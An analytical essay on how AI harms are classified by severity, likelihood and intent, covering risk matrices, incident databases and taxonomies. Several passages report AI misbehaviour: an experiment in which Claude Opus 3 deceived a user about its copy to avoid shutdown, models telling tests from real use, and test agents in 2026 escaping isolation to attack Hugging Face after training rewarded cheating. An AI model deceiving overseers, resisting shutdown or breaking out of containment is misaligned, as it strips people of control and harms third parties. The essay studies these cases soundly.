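Ten incidents are too few to establish how reliable the rankings are, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study. The pilot also didn't cover the three newer kinds of harm. Psychological and epistemic harm are probably among the hardest to rate, because outsiders can't observe them directly.

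### The same level can mean very different harms

A $2 million loss to a company and a crash that kills 90 people both score 3. A leak of two million people's personal data and an attack that kills half a million people both score 4.

Mylius intended the levels for comparisons within one kind of harm and doesn't claim that they are equivalent across kinds. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a chart that groups incidents by their "highest rating in any category", which only makes sense if a 4 for privacy is about as bad as a 4 for deaths. Participants in the expert survey were also told to use the highest level that applied. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

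Using only the highest rating also ignores harms that add up. Gomez and colleagues examined a case in which people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. They thought a single image might score 2 or 3 and the whole pattern 4 or 5. But when they applied the scale's numerical definitions, the pattern scored 3 for several kinds of harm and 4 for none, and the scale had no rule for combining the 3s.

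An analyst could set exchange rates between kinds of harm. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, then 90 deaths equal a loss of $900 million, which would be rated 4 instead of 3. But somebody has to choose the rates, and it's hard to know how to set one for voter suppression or discrimination. Gomez and colleagues accept that any shared scale involves such value judgements. They also warn that numerical thresholds favour harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, over diffuse ones.

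### Averages hide extremes

Suppose one type of failure always scores 3, while another scores 1 half the time and 5 the other half. Both average 3. If the harm is physical, the first kills at most 99 people each time. The second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million, so its expected death toll is over 500,000, at least 5,000 times as high.

Real ratings show a milder version of this. In the expert survey, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied at a mean severity of 3.49, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 16.6% for competition. A simple remedy is to publish the whole distribution, as MIT FutureTech does by charting the probability experts gave to each of the five severity levels.

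*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) measures how concentrated the severity scores are for each kind of harm, using extensions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It covers 1,498 incidents from the tracker, each with 30 scores because the tracker rated direct, indirect and inferred harm separately for all ten kinds. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms had the most concentrated scores.

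Giudici and colleagues suggest that these kinds of harm may deserve a closer look, which is reasonable, but concentration doesn't measure severity. If almost no incidents damage the environment, nearly all the environmental scores will be at the bottom of the scale, and they will look concentrated even if the few exceptions were mild.

### Why ranks can't be multiplied

To set priorities, many organisations use a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Some multiply the two ranks to get a score. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

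Part of the trouble is that ranks only give an order. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The five levels could just as well have the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists as one of the options. The levels would stay in the same order, but the products might not:

| Risk | Severity level | Likelihood level | Score with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Score with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
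|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare catastrophe | 5 | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 16 × 1 = 16 |
| Occasional minor harm | 2 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

With the usual numbers, the minor harm comes first. With the doubling numbers, the catastrophe does, although neither risk has changed.

A matrix can rank risks wrongly even without multiplication, because each category covers a wide range. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the weekly leak gets a higher rating for severity because each spill is bigger. The weekly leak therefore counts as a "high" risk and the hourly one as "medium", even though the hourly leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. Triage software that harms one patient at a time in hundreds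 of hospitals could be underrated in the same way.

Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. When severe risks are rare and mild ones common, as one would expect for AI failures, a matrix can do worse than random guessing.

The problem may be smaller in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's criticism on 12 infection risks from blood transfusions in Canada. The more severe infections did tend to be rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, and the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix correctly placed the "medium" risks above the "low" ones. A reversal appeared only when Vatanpour and colleagues added four artificial data points. They had also chosen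 the severity numbers themselves, so the test depended partly on their judgement. They recommend that organisations keep using matrices, but only to inform decisions.

For AI failures with usable data, estimating deaths or losses per year directly is safer, as in the earlier examples of the triage model and the blackout. Where only ranks exist, an analyst can still sort by severity and show likelihood in a separate column.

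### Outcome luck

Hoffmann and Frase describe a self-driving car that can't detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The car might hit a pedestrian, narrowly miss one who jumps out of the way, or cross an empty junction. The fault is the same each time, but the outcome depends on luck. In a similar case in 2016, an Uber car in self-driving mode ran a red light and nearly hit another car.

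Suppose the fault occurs 1,000 times, 990 of them at empty junctions, and the other ten result in nine narrow escapes and one death. The death scores 3 for physical harm, and the other 999 events score 1 because the tracker's "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm. A regulator who reads only the top of the list will first hear of the fault when someone dies, probably after several narrow escapes. Legal reporting duties often have the same weakness, because most apply only after harm has occurred, as Gomez and colleagues point out.

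The usual reply is that raters can score potential severity as well. Gomez and colleagues did this for Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues scored the realised harm at 2 or 3 but the potential harm at 4 or 5, and the case met their criteria for an alert.

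Worst-case severity ratings depend on how much bad luck raters imagine. A car that misses a red light could hit one pedestrian or a fuel tanker outside a school. With enough bad luck, almost any failure could become a catastrophe, so raters need a rule about which outcomes count as plausible. Even with a rule, they may disagree. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, raters separately coded a random sample of 150. Their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on "worst-case" flags.

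Gomez and colleagues avoid some of this guesswork with a short list of events that call for escalation even if no one has been hurt. The list includes AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a developer's loss of control over its system. They took the idea from WHO rules that require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Such a list needs no severity score, but its writers must anticipate each danger, so a regulator would still depend on the raters for an unfamiliar kind of near miss.

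## Whose intent does a taxonomy record, and what does it tell you?

A severity rating depends partly on luck, whereas an attacker's intent is the same whether or not the attack succeeds. Sorting failures by intent shows engineers whether they face an opponent who will adapt to their defences. However, "intent" can refer to a user, a developer or an AI system, and taxonomies often record only one of these. They most often leave out whether the developer foresaw the failure. Counts of intentional incidents have the same weakness, and they also depend on which incidents the press covers.

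### Why start with intent?

Suppose the makers of the triage software add a check that catches nine in ten of the low scores caused by missing blood tests. It will probably go on catching about nine in ten, because nobody is leaving out blood tests to get around it. But once thieves hear that the bank hold in the fraud case applies only to new recipients, they can have the pensioner add the recipient a week early.

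The gap widens when engineers combine several defences. Three independent checks that each miss one random error in ten will together miss one in a thousand, but an attacker needs to find only one request that gets past all three. A system that copes well with random errors can therefore still cope badly with an attacker. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes image classifiers that fail when someone changes a single pixel, and an experiment in which deliberately chosen disturbances exposed failures in a learning system that random ones would almost never have triggered.

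How well deterrence and access limits work also depends on intent. The threat of prison may deter a thief, but vetting users does little to prevent honest mistakes, since a conscientious nurse would pass any vetting and might still trust a wrong score. Courts, too, usually treat planned harm more severely than careless harm.

The main objection to sorting failures by intent is that the remedy is often the same whether or not the failure was deliberate. If a power-grid controller accepts an absurd command, it needs a limit on the commands it accepts, whether the command came from a saboteur or a tired operator. Intent matters most when a defence would work against only one of them.

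### Two groupings that use intent

Researchers at Google DeepMind based a safety plan on this difference. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They group the paths to harm by which defences would work, and so by features such as "which actor, if any, has bad intent". There are four areas:

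- **Misuse:** a user deliberately has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** the harm comes from many people, organisations or AI systems acting on one another, and changing one person's behaviour or one system wouldn't have prevented it.

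Misuse and misalignment each involve an adversary. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues would keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors by protecting the model's weights, restricting access to vetted users and monitoring use. They would have testers attack these safeguards, and would give them extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might try much harder. Against misalignment, they would first try to train the system well, then treat it as an untrusted insider in case the training failed.

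They leave mistakes out of the plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They argue that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they concede this is partly because "severe" is such a high bar. I would still be cautious, because people tend to make different mistakes at different times, while thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake on the same day.

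Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and leave gaps. For example, if a misaligned system recruited a criminal to steal its weights, that would be both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues would combine the defences from both areas in such cases. Google DeepMind (2025) also used a different name for the third area when it announced the paper, calling it "accidents" instead of "mistakes".

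The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, groups risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The two groupings only partly match.

| Who, if anyone, means harm | Shah and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Misuse | Malicious use |
| The AI system | Misalignment | Malfunctions, under "loss of control" |
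| Nobody; the system gets something wrong | Mistakes | Malfunctions, under "reliability challenges" |
| Nobody; many actors affect one another | Structural risks | Systemic risks, if the cause is widespread use of AI |
| The developer | No clear place | Malicious use |

The most important difference is where the taxonomies place an AI system that works against its developers. Shah and colleagues give it its own area, while the international report groups it with made-up facts and faulty code as a "malfunction". The report notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing could miss dangerous capabilities. A reader might overlook this problem by taking "malfunction" to mean something that more testing would fix.

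The report's third category, systemic risks, covers risks that result from widespread use of general-purpose AI, whether or not anyone intended them. It can therefore include deliberate acts. The 2025 edition listed copyright infringement as a systemic risk, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), although a company may copy books on purpose. The first category also covers more than malice, since the 2026 chapter on manipulation includes companion apps that make users dependent without anyone having planned it.

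The last row of the table shows a gap in DeepMind's version. Misuse and misalignment both involve harm that the developer didn't want, so neither category covers a government that builds a system to hunt down dissidents when the system obeys. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) explain in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an AI system that reliably does what people want can also help people who want terrible things. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. A funder who looked only at misalignment could therefore count a change as progress without noticing that it had shifted some of the danger to misuse.

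### Three questions in one word

Anyone classifying the triage death as intentional or unintentional has to decide whose intent counts, whether it must cover the outcome as well as the act, and whether foresight is enough. The programmers meant to write the gap-filling rule, but nobody meant the woman to die. The managers may have foreseen a death without wanting one.

| Case | Person or group | Was the act deliberate? | Did they aim at the harm? | Did they foresee it? |
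|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Programmers who wrote the rule | Yes | No | Perhaps not |
| Triage | Managers who put the model into use | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Fraud | Thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud | Maker of the voice-cloning software | Yes, in releasing it | No | Probably, as a general risk |
| Blackout | Each trading firm | Yes, in running its agent | No | No |

Every row has a "yes" in the first column of answers, but only the thief's row has one in the second. The word "intentional" can refer to any of the three columns. Scott and Yampolskiy use it for deliberate acts without malice, while the MIT definition refers to an "expected outcome", which is closer to foresight. Coders could therefore give the managers different codes under the two schemes even if they agreed on every fact.

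Computer scientists had a more careful scheme long before either of these. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, classify the faults that make computer systems fail. They use eight facets with two values each, which allows 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Three of the facets concern the people who introduced the fault:

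- **Objective:** did the person want to cause harm (malicious) or not (non-malicious)?
- **Intent:** did the fault come from a decision (deliberate) or from something the person did unawares (non-deliberate)?
- **Capability:** was the fault an accident, or did it come from a lack of professional competence?

Separating objective from intent lets a taxonomy classify faults that are deliberate but not malicious. Avizienis and colleagues trace many of these faults to trade-offs, as when developers give up some safety to save money or keep a system fast. The gap-filling rule fits this category well, since the programmers chose it so that the model could score patients without waiting for the laboratory. A scheme with only "malicious" and "accidental" would have to put the rule under "accidental", together with typing errors.

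Their third facet is harder to apply. Avizienis and colleagues accept that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether a fault was due to incompetence, and a coder working from a news story has neither.

The scheme has two limits when applied to AI failures. It covers only systems that don't work as they should, so it excludes the voice-cloning fraud, where the software worked perfectly. It also has no separate facet for foresight, so developers who knew that a shortcut might kill someone get the same "deliberate, non-malicious" code as developers who thought it was safe.

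### Is a foreseeable disaster an accident?

Discussions of AI risk long relied on two categories, accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added a third, structural perspective. They asked how a technology changes people's situation, as well as how it might break or be abused. For example, it might make attack hard to tell from defence, or make a competition look winner-take-all. In the blackout case, each firm may have tested its own agent properly and still have had no reason to pay for joint tests with its rivals.

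Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, went further, arguing that most AI x-risk (existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) is structural, like climate change. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so he thinks "misuse" is the wrong word. But many people will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He argues that calling it an accident when such a gamble goes wrong excuses people who knew better or should have.

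Several other AI researchers disagreed in the comments. John Wentworth said he associates "accident" with an obvious risk that nobody dealt with, since industrial accidents usually happen that way. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the official inquiry into the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, gave the Boeing 737 Max crashes as another example. To him, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests no particular person or company was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming developers would lead people to think more careful developers were the whole solution.

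Others wanted to keep the distinction because newcomers need it. Byrnes finds that people who hear about AI killing everyone tend to assume somebody would have ordered it to, however often he explains that he means the opposite. When another commenter proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", Rob Bensinger objected that researchers would notice that they don't feel reckless and conclude that the warning wasn't about them. He thought the problem with "accident" was instead that it sounds minor.

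To test whether the dispute was only verbal, Byrnes also asked whether Krueger would still object if everyone replaced "accident" with a phrase meaning "an incident that the people who started the AGI did not specifically want". Krueger would, for two reasons. He expected people to go on treating such events as unforeseeable, which is a point about words. But he also thought the phrase assumes a single AGI started by a single team, which leaves out dangers that arise between teams.

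The second reason raises a real disagreement, and Byrnes partly accepted it. He imagined a war in which two countries each use AGI to win, and everyone dies in the crossfire. He wouldn't call this an accident, because the systems did what their designers asked, but he wouldn't necessarily call it misuse either. He agreed that the two categories were "not a good dichotomy" for existential risk from AGI. He still found it useful to ask whether a system did what its designers wanted, and regarded unclear cases as exceptions. Krueger was less sure, because people's intentions seldom cover every outcome.

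Most of the exchange, then, was about what "accident" implies. Both sides accept that an event can be unintended and still be somebody's fault. A taxonomy with a separate facet for foresight would settle the dispute over the word, because a coder could record an event as "unintended, foreseen" without deciding whether to call it an accident.

The remaining dispute is about where most of the danger comes from, and Krueger's post conflates two answers, negligence and structural risk. Negligence means that somebody failed to take reasonable care. A structural risk, as Shah and colleagues later defined it, is one that no single actor could have removed by behaving differently. A monopolist that skips its safety tests is negligent, but the harm may not be structural. Several firms can also cause a structural disaster without any of them being negligent. If negligence is the larger problem, inspections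 and liability should help a great deal. If structural risk is, firms will also need agreements with their competitors.

Krueger's complaint still applies to the DeepMind areas, even though they include structural risks. The areas separate misuse, misalignment and mistakes by what the user wanted and what the AI system knew. Harm could therefore be classed as a "mistake" whether the developer had tested the system for years or released it despite clear warnings.

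### Can an AI system intend harm?

In a taxonomy, calling a system's behaviour intentional is useful if it helps people predict that behaviour. The label helps if the system tries another route to the same result when the first is blocked, and if it stops the behaviour once that no longer leads to the result. The triage model does neither. Once the hospital supplies the missing blood tests, the model doesn't look for another way to neglect the patient.

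The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which the opposite happened. Researchers told Claude Opus 3, an older model from Anthropic, to defend its goal no matter what, and then showed it messages suggesting that it would soon be replaced. When a user asked about a copy of the model on another server, the model reasoned in writing that an admission could lead people to find another way to shut it down. It then replied that it wasn't sure how the copy had got there. Here "intentional" suggests that the model would answer more openly if honesty carried no risk to its goal, which researchers could test. But the researchers had told the model to defend that goal, so a coder who recorded only the model's intent would leave out part of the explanation.

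Shah and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they define misalignment as harm that an AI system causes "knowingly". They use the word very broadly, to cover both a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias and one that has learned in training to believe a harmful action is good. This keeps the definition short but weakens the link between intent and defence. A model that schemes against its developers may adapt to their safeguards, whereas one with a fixed bias probably won't, and ordinary testing might find the bias. Both count as misalignment, but only the scheming model clearly needs to be treated as an enemy.

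Lawyers have a different reason to be wary of AI intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) note that many laws make liability depend on a state of mind. Under US law, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Ayres and Balkin argue that present AI systems don't have intentions as people do. If courts looked for that state of mind in a chatbot, they wouldn't find it, and the company behind the chatbot might escape liability.

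They would have the law apply objective standards instead. A court could ask whether the behaviour met a standard of reasonable care, or presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions. For some risks, it could impose liability without fault. The duties would fall on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the systems.

This is persuasive for liability, because a court can compensate the victim without settling what goes on inside a model. Engineers still need to know whether a system will work around their safeguards. A taxonomy could serve both courts and engineers by recording what the people involved knew and, separately, whether the system changed its behaviour to get past an obstacle. Annotators could often establish the second from logs, without a theory of machine minds.

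### How many incidents are intentional?

Malicious intent looked rare in 2021, when Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and found some degree of it in eight, or 9%. These included three cases in which people had manipulated AI systems into showing unsuitable content or producing hate speech, two hacks, one of which was a theft of cryptocurrency, and a fake video of a public official.

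In the other two cases, Williams and Yampolskiy thought the AI itself could be seen as malicious. Video game characters had exploited a bug to overpower human players, and Wikipedia bots had kept undoing one another's edits. Williams and Yampolskiy explained both by goals that put the systems in conflict with someone else. That is a weak sense of malice, and the Wikipedia bots would probably fail the test of looking for another route. Without these two cases, the share falls to 7%.

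Later figures are much higher:

| Source | Incidents | Label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Yampolskiy | 92 | Some malicious intent | 9% |
| AI Incident Database, MIT labels | 988 | Intentional | 42% |
| AI Incident Database, MIT labels | 988 | Malicious actors and misuse | 29% |
| AI Incident Tracker, an earlier version | About 1,200 | Intentional | 51% |
| AI Incident Tracker, an earlier version | About 1,200 | Malicious actors | 35% |
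| AI Incident Tracker, incidents reported in 2025 | Not given | Malicious actors | 57% |

The 9% and the 51% aren't comparable, because the first counts malice and the second counts expected outcomes. At least 16% of incidents in the tracker were intentional but fell outside the "malicious actors" domain. A fairer comparison is between 9% and 35%, which is still a large rise. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation explain much of that rise, accounting for 329 of the tracker's 426 incidents with malicious actors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating video, voices or images are now involved in about half of the reported incidents.

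The labels don't show whose intent the coders had in mind. Coders labelled 416 incidents in the AI Incident Database as intentional but only 289 as caused mainly by a human or "other", so they must have labelled an AI system as the main cause of at least 127 intentional incidents. So many AI systems are unlikely to have had intent of their own. The database's example of an intentional risk is an AI system that somebody "intentionally programmed to act deceptively", where the intent is the programmer's. A deepfake scam could also be labelled as intentional and caused by AI if the coder treated the video generator as the cause and the scammer's purpose as the intent.

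Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern of misuse in a much larger collection. For *RiskNet*, they used language models to find reports of AI incidents in hundreds of millions of news articles, and grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. The most common subdomain was a lack of capability or robustness, at 20%. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came second at 18%, and fraud, scams and manipulation third at 12%. An incident can have several labels, so the last two figures can't be added to give a total for misuse.

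At most six of the 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database (0.6%) fall in the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The share in RiskNet is about 30 times as high. Labelling errors and the different periods covered may explain some of the gap, but the choice of sources probably matters too. Volunteers and experts submit incidents to the database, whereas about two-thirds of RiskNet's incident reports come from one commercial collection of negative Chinese-language news about AI.

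RiskNet also labels each incident as intentional or unintentional, but not reliably enough for precise totals. The model that Zhang and colleagues used for the whole collection got the intent label right 78% of the time in tests. If only 10% of incidents were really intentional, and the model mislabelled 22% of each kind, it would label about 28% as intentional. Zhang and colleagues recommend the labels for studying the collection as a whole, but advise against using them to judge individual cases.

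### What news reports can and cannot show

News-based collections can establish that a kind of harm happens, such as thieves cloning voices, and they often show how. They can't show what share of AI failures is deliberate, because editors don't choose stories to be representative. If a year has 1,000 deliberate harms and 10,000 accidental ones, and the press covers 5% of the deliberate harms and 0.5% of the accidental ones, a database will receive 50 of each. Half of its incidents will be deliberate, compared with about 9% of all the harms that year.

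Nobody knows how much deliberate or unintentional harm incident databases miss, or even which kind they miss more. A scam makes a good story because it has a villain and a victim, while a slightly wrong triage score may go unnoticed. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment, so databases may also miss a great deal of deliberate harm.

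*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news outlets emphasise social, economic and environmental risks and pay less attention to risks from how people interact with AI, with significant differences between countries. Adding more news-based sources won't necessarily correct this imbalance. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor also finds its incidents in the international press, so if it agreed with another news-based count, both could have the same bias.

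The rise in intentional incidents since 2021 therefore has several possible explanations. Cheap voice and video generators have probably led to more fraud, but reporters may also have lost interest in chatbots that merely get things wrong. Banks and hospitals could help separate these explanations because they know how many payments or patients they handle. A bank that recorded every cloned-voice scam among a million transfers could report a rate, and changes in news coverage would be much less likely to explain a later rise in that rate.

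## Where do taxonomies that mix intent with outcome mislead?

Categories that combine what happened with what somebody intended can produce a wrong ranking even when the records are complete. They can make a large harm look small, count one danger twice, or class systems that did exactly what their owners wanted as failures. Published taxonomies contain an example of each error. Recording the outcome separately from each party's intent avoids most of these errors, and two recent break-ins by AI agents show how much the separation matters.

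### One outcome in two categories

In the invented chatbot case, a wrong permit deadline cost a city's residents €120,000 in late fees. The MIT domain taxonomy would put this under "false or misleading information", which Slattery and colleagues limit to AI systems that "inadvertently" produce or spread falsehoods. If a hostile group had used an AI system to spread the same wrong date on purpose, the residents would have lost just as much, but the case would go under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", in the domain for malicious actors.

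This split affects how neglected a topic looks. In a 2025 version of the repository, which covered 65 documents, Slattery and colleagues listed misinformation among the less frequently discussed domains because only 46% of the documents mentioned it. Yet 51% mentioned the single subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence. Some of those documents may discuss only surveillance, so adding the two figures wouldn't give the share that discusses AI-generated falsehoods of either kind. That share is at least 46%, and probably much higher.

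Splitting an outcome by intent can also change its rank. Suppose falsehoods spread with AI do 100 units of harm a year, 55 from deliberate lies and 45 from honest errors, while AI-assisted cyberattacks do 60. Falsehoods rank above cyberattacks as a single category, but below them if lies and errors are listed separately.

| Place | Falsehoods split by intent | Falsehoods kept together |
|---|---|---|
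| 1 | Cyberattacks: 60 | Falsehoods: 100 |
| 2 | Deliberate falsehoods: 55 | Cyberattacks: 60 |
| 3 | Accidental falsehoods: 45 | |

A funder with money for only the top entry would choose cyberattacks from the split list and falsehoods from the merged one, although the losses are the same in both. With these totals, splitting falsehoods by intent reverses the order whenever the deliberate share is between 40% and 60%. A split of 70 and 30 would leave deliberate falsehoods at the top, but still understate the total losses from falsehoods. Finer splits make the problem worse. If the same 100 units were divided into three equal parts, each part would rank below another entry worth 34.

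How much the split matters depends on the remedies. Suppose a public fact-checking service would prevent 30% of the harm from each kind of falsehood, or 30 units in total. For the same money, a security programme would prevent 40% of the harm from cyberattacks, or 24 units. The fact-checking service is better value, but an analyst using the split list would credit it with 16.5 units in one row and 13.5 in another. Both figures are below 24, so the security programme would look better.

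If no remedy works on both kinds of falsehood, separating them does less damage and may even help. Training a chatbot to make fewer errors won't stop a propagandist, so a funder should judge that training against the 45 units it could affect.

A real ranking may contain the same reversal. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their top three concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6% chose the loss of consensus reality. The MIT taxonomy attributes that loss to personalised AI-generated misinformation. A category combining it with disinformation would have come first unless most of the experts who picked one also picked the other. Merging other related categories could change the order again. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so the overlap could be checked.

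Severity scores are less sensitive to splitting because each of the five levels covers a wide range. A $50 million loss scores 3, and so does each half of it. Splitting changes the score only when the total is near a boundary. For example, a $150 million loss scores 4, while each half scores 3.

Slattery and colleagues suggest using their two taxonomies together, for instance to find the intentional and unintentional versions of discrimination and toxicity. This works when a domain's definition doesn't specify intent. But the definition of "false or misleading information" excludes intentional cases, so a search for them in that domain should find almost nothing, since coders who follow the definition will have filed them elsewhere.

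### A purpose and a hazard side by side

Another MIT subdomain, "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", covers things that people do with AI on purpose, while the subdomain "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers a hazard that could lead to harm through misuse, misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote that the two "answer different questions" and overlap in practice. Their example is an AI system that helps make a biological weapon, which plausibly belongs in both.

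The equivalent in the triage case would be to list "deaths from late treatment" and "software with untested rules" as separate risks. The untested rule caused the death, so a hospital that added up the two would count the woman twice.

A danger looks larger when categories overlap and smaller when it is split among them. In the expert survey, experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and both categories ranked in the top five for severity. If the experts had the same disasters in mind both times, the chance of at least one is about 21.5%. If the disasters were separate and independent, it would be about 38%. It's unclear from the survey which figure is closer, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about joint probabilities.

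The repository's coders gave each entry only one domain, so the total is right, but the size of each category depends on what the coder noticed first. In the 2025 version, weapons and cyberattacks made up 5% of the 1,612 risks (about 80 entries) and dangerous capabilities made up 4% (about 65). Moving about ten borderline entries from the first category to the second could reverse their order.

Dangerous capability and malicious intent are each useful categories. A developer can limit a dangerous capability without knowing who might abuse it, and police can pursue a group that wants a weapon even if they don't know which model it will use. Ranking the two against each other is misleading because it implies that money spent on one does nothing for the other.

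### Systems that work as intended

Scott and Yampolskiy start from an engineering definition of failure, the "nonperformance or inability" of a system to perform its expected function. Yet their list of failures includes software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre on Chinese social media. They acknowledge that the software has "exactly its intended effect" but call it a failure because many Western observers would consider the consequences harmful.

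The same list includes social media filters that mistook abstract art for nudity. Better image recognition would fix the art filter, but better recognition of forbidden topics would make the political filter more effective at the censorship Scott and Yampolskiy object to. An engineer who treated both entries as filtering errors could therefore end up helping the censors.

Including such systems also raises the share of failures counted as trivially preventable. Scott and Yampolskiy code 8 of 43 entries (19%) this way, but at least three of the eight did what their owners wanted: the Tiananmen filter, China's social credit scoring, and software that monitors workers' moods and pupils' attention. Without these three, the share falls to 5 of 40 (13%).

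These cases are still worth recording because people who can't read about the massacre are affected, and a list without such cases would include only the harms that the owners of AI systems regret. Adding a field for whether the system did what its operator wanted would solve most of the problem. Engineers studying reliability could then count the cases marked "no", and human rights researchers could study those marked "yes".

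### Two break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test used *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and each was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluation group. About 700 of those agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face said the attack affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

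People directed the other break-in. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored, misled the company's coding agent about the purpose of the work and broke into a few of the targets. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

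The table codes the two cases facet by facet, using the tracker's five levels for severity.

| Facet | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Espionage, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm | Access to five customer datasets | Theft of private data from a few organisations |
| Severity | Probably 1 or 2, depending on what the datasets held | 2 or higher; Anthropic gives no number of people affected |
| Aim of the people using the system | To measure hacking ability | To spy |
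| What the developer foresaw | Disputed | That such attacks would develop, though not how quickly |
| Aim of the AI system | To pass the test | To complete tasks presented as legitimate security work |
| Mechanism | Weak isolation, test problems that may have had no solution, training that had reinforced cheating | Deception of the model, automation of the attackers' work |
| Who could have prevented it | Mainly OpenAI | The attackers, by refraining; otherwise Anthropic and the targets |

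The Hugging Face case would rank near the bottom of a severity list based on realised harm. Its potential severity was higher, because the agents gained extensive control over some of the platform's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

OpenAI was both the developer and the user in this case, and it wanted some hacking. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, said the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. Someone classifying the incident who recorded only whether OpenAI intended "hacking" could justify answering yes or no.

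OpenAI writes of dangerous actions "that no human directed". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Both claims can be true, because an attack that nobody wanted may still be one that OpenAI should have expected.

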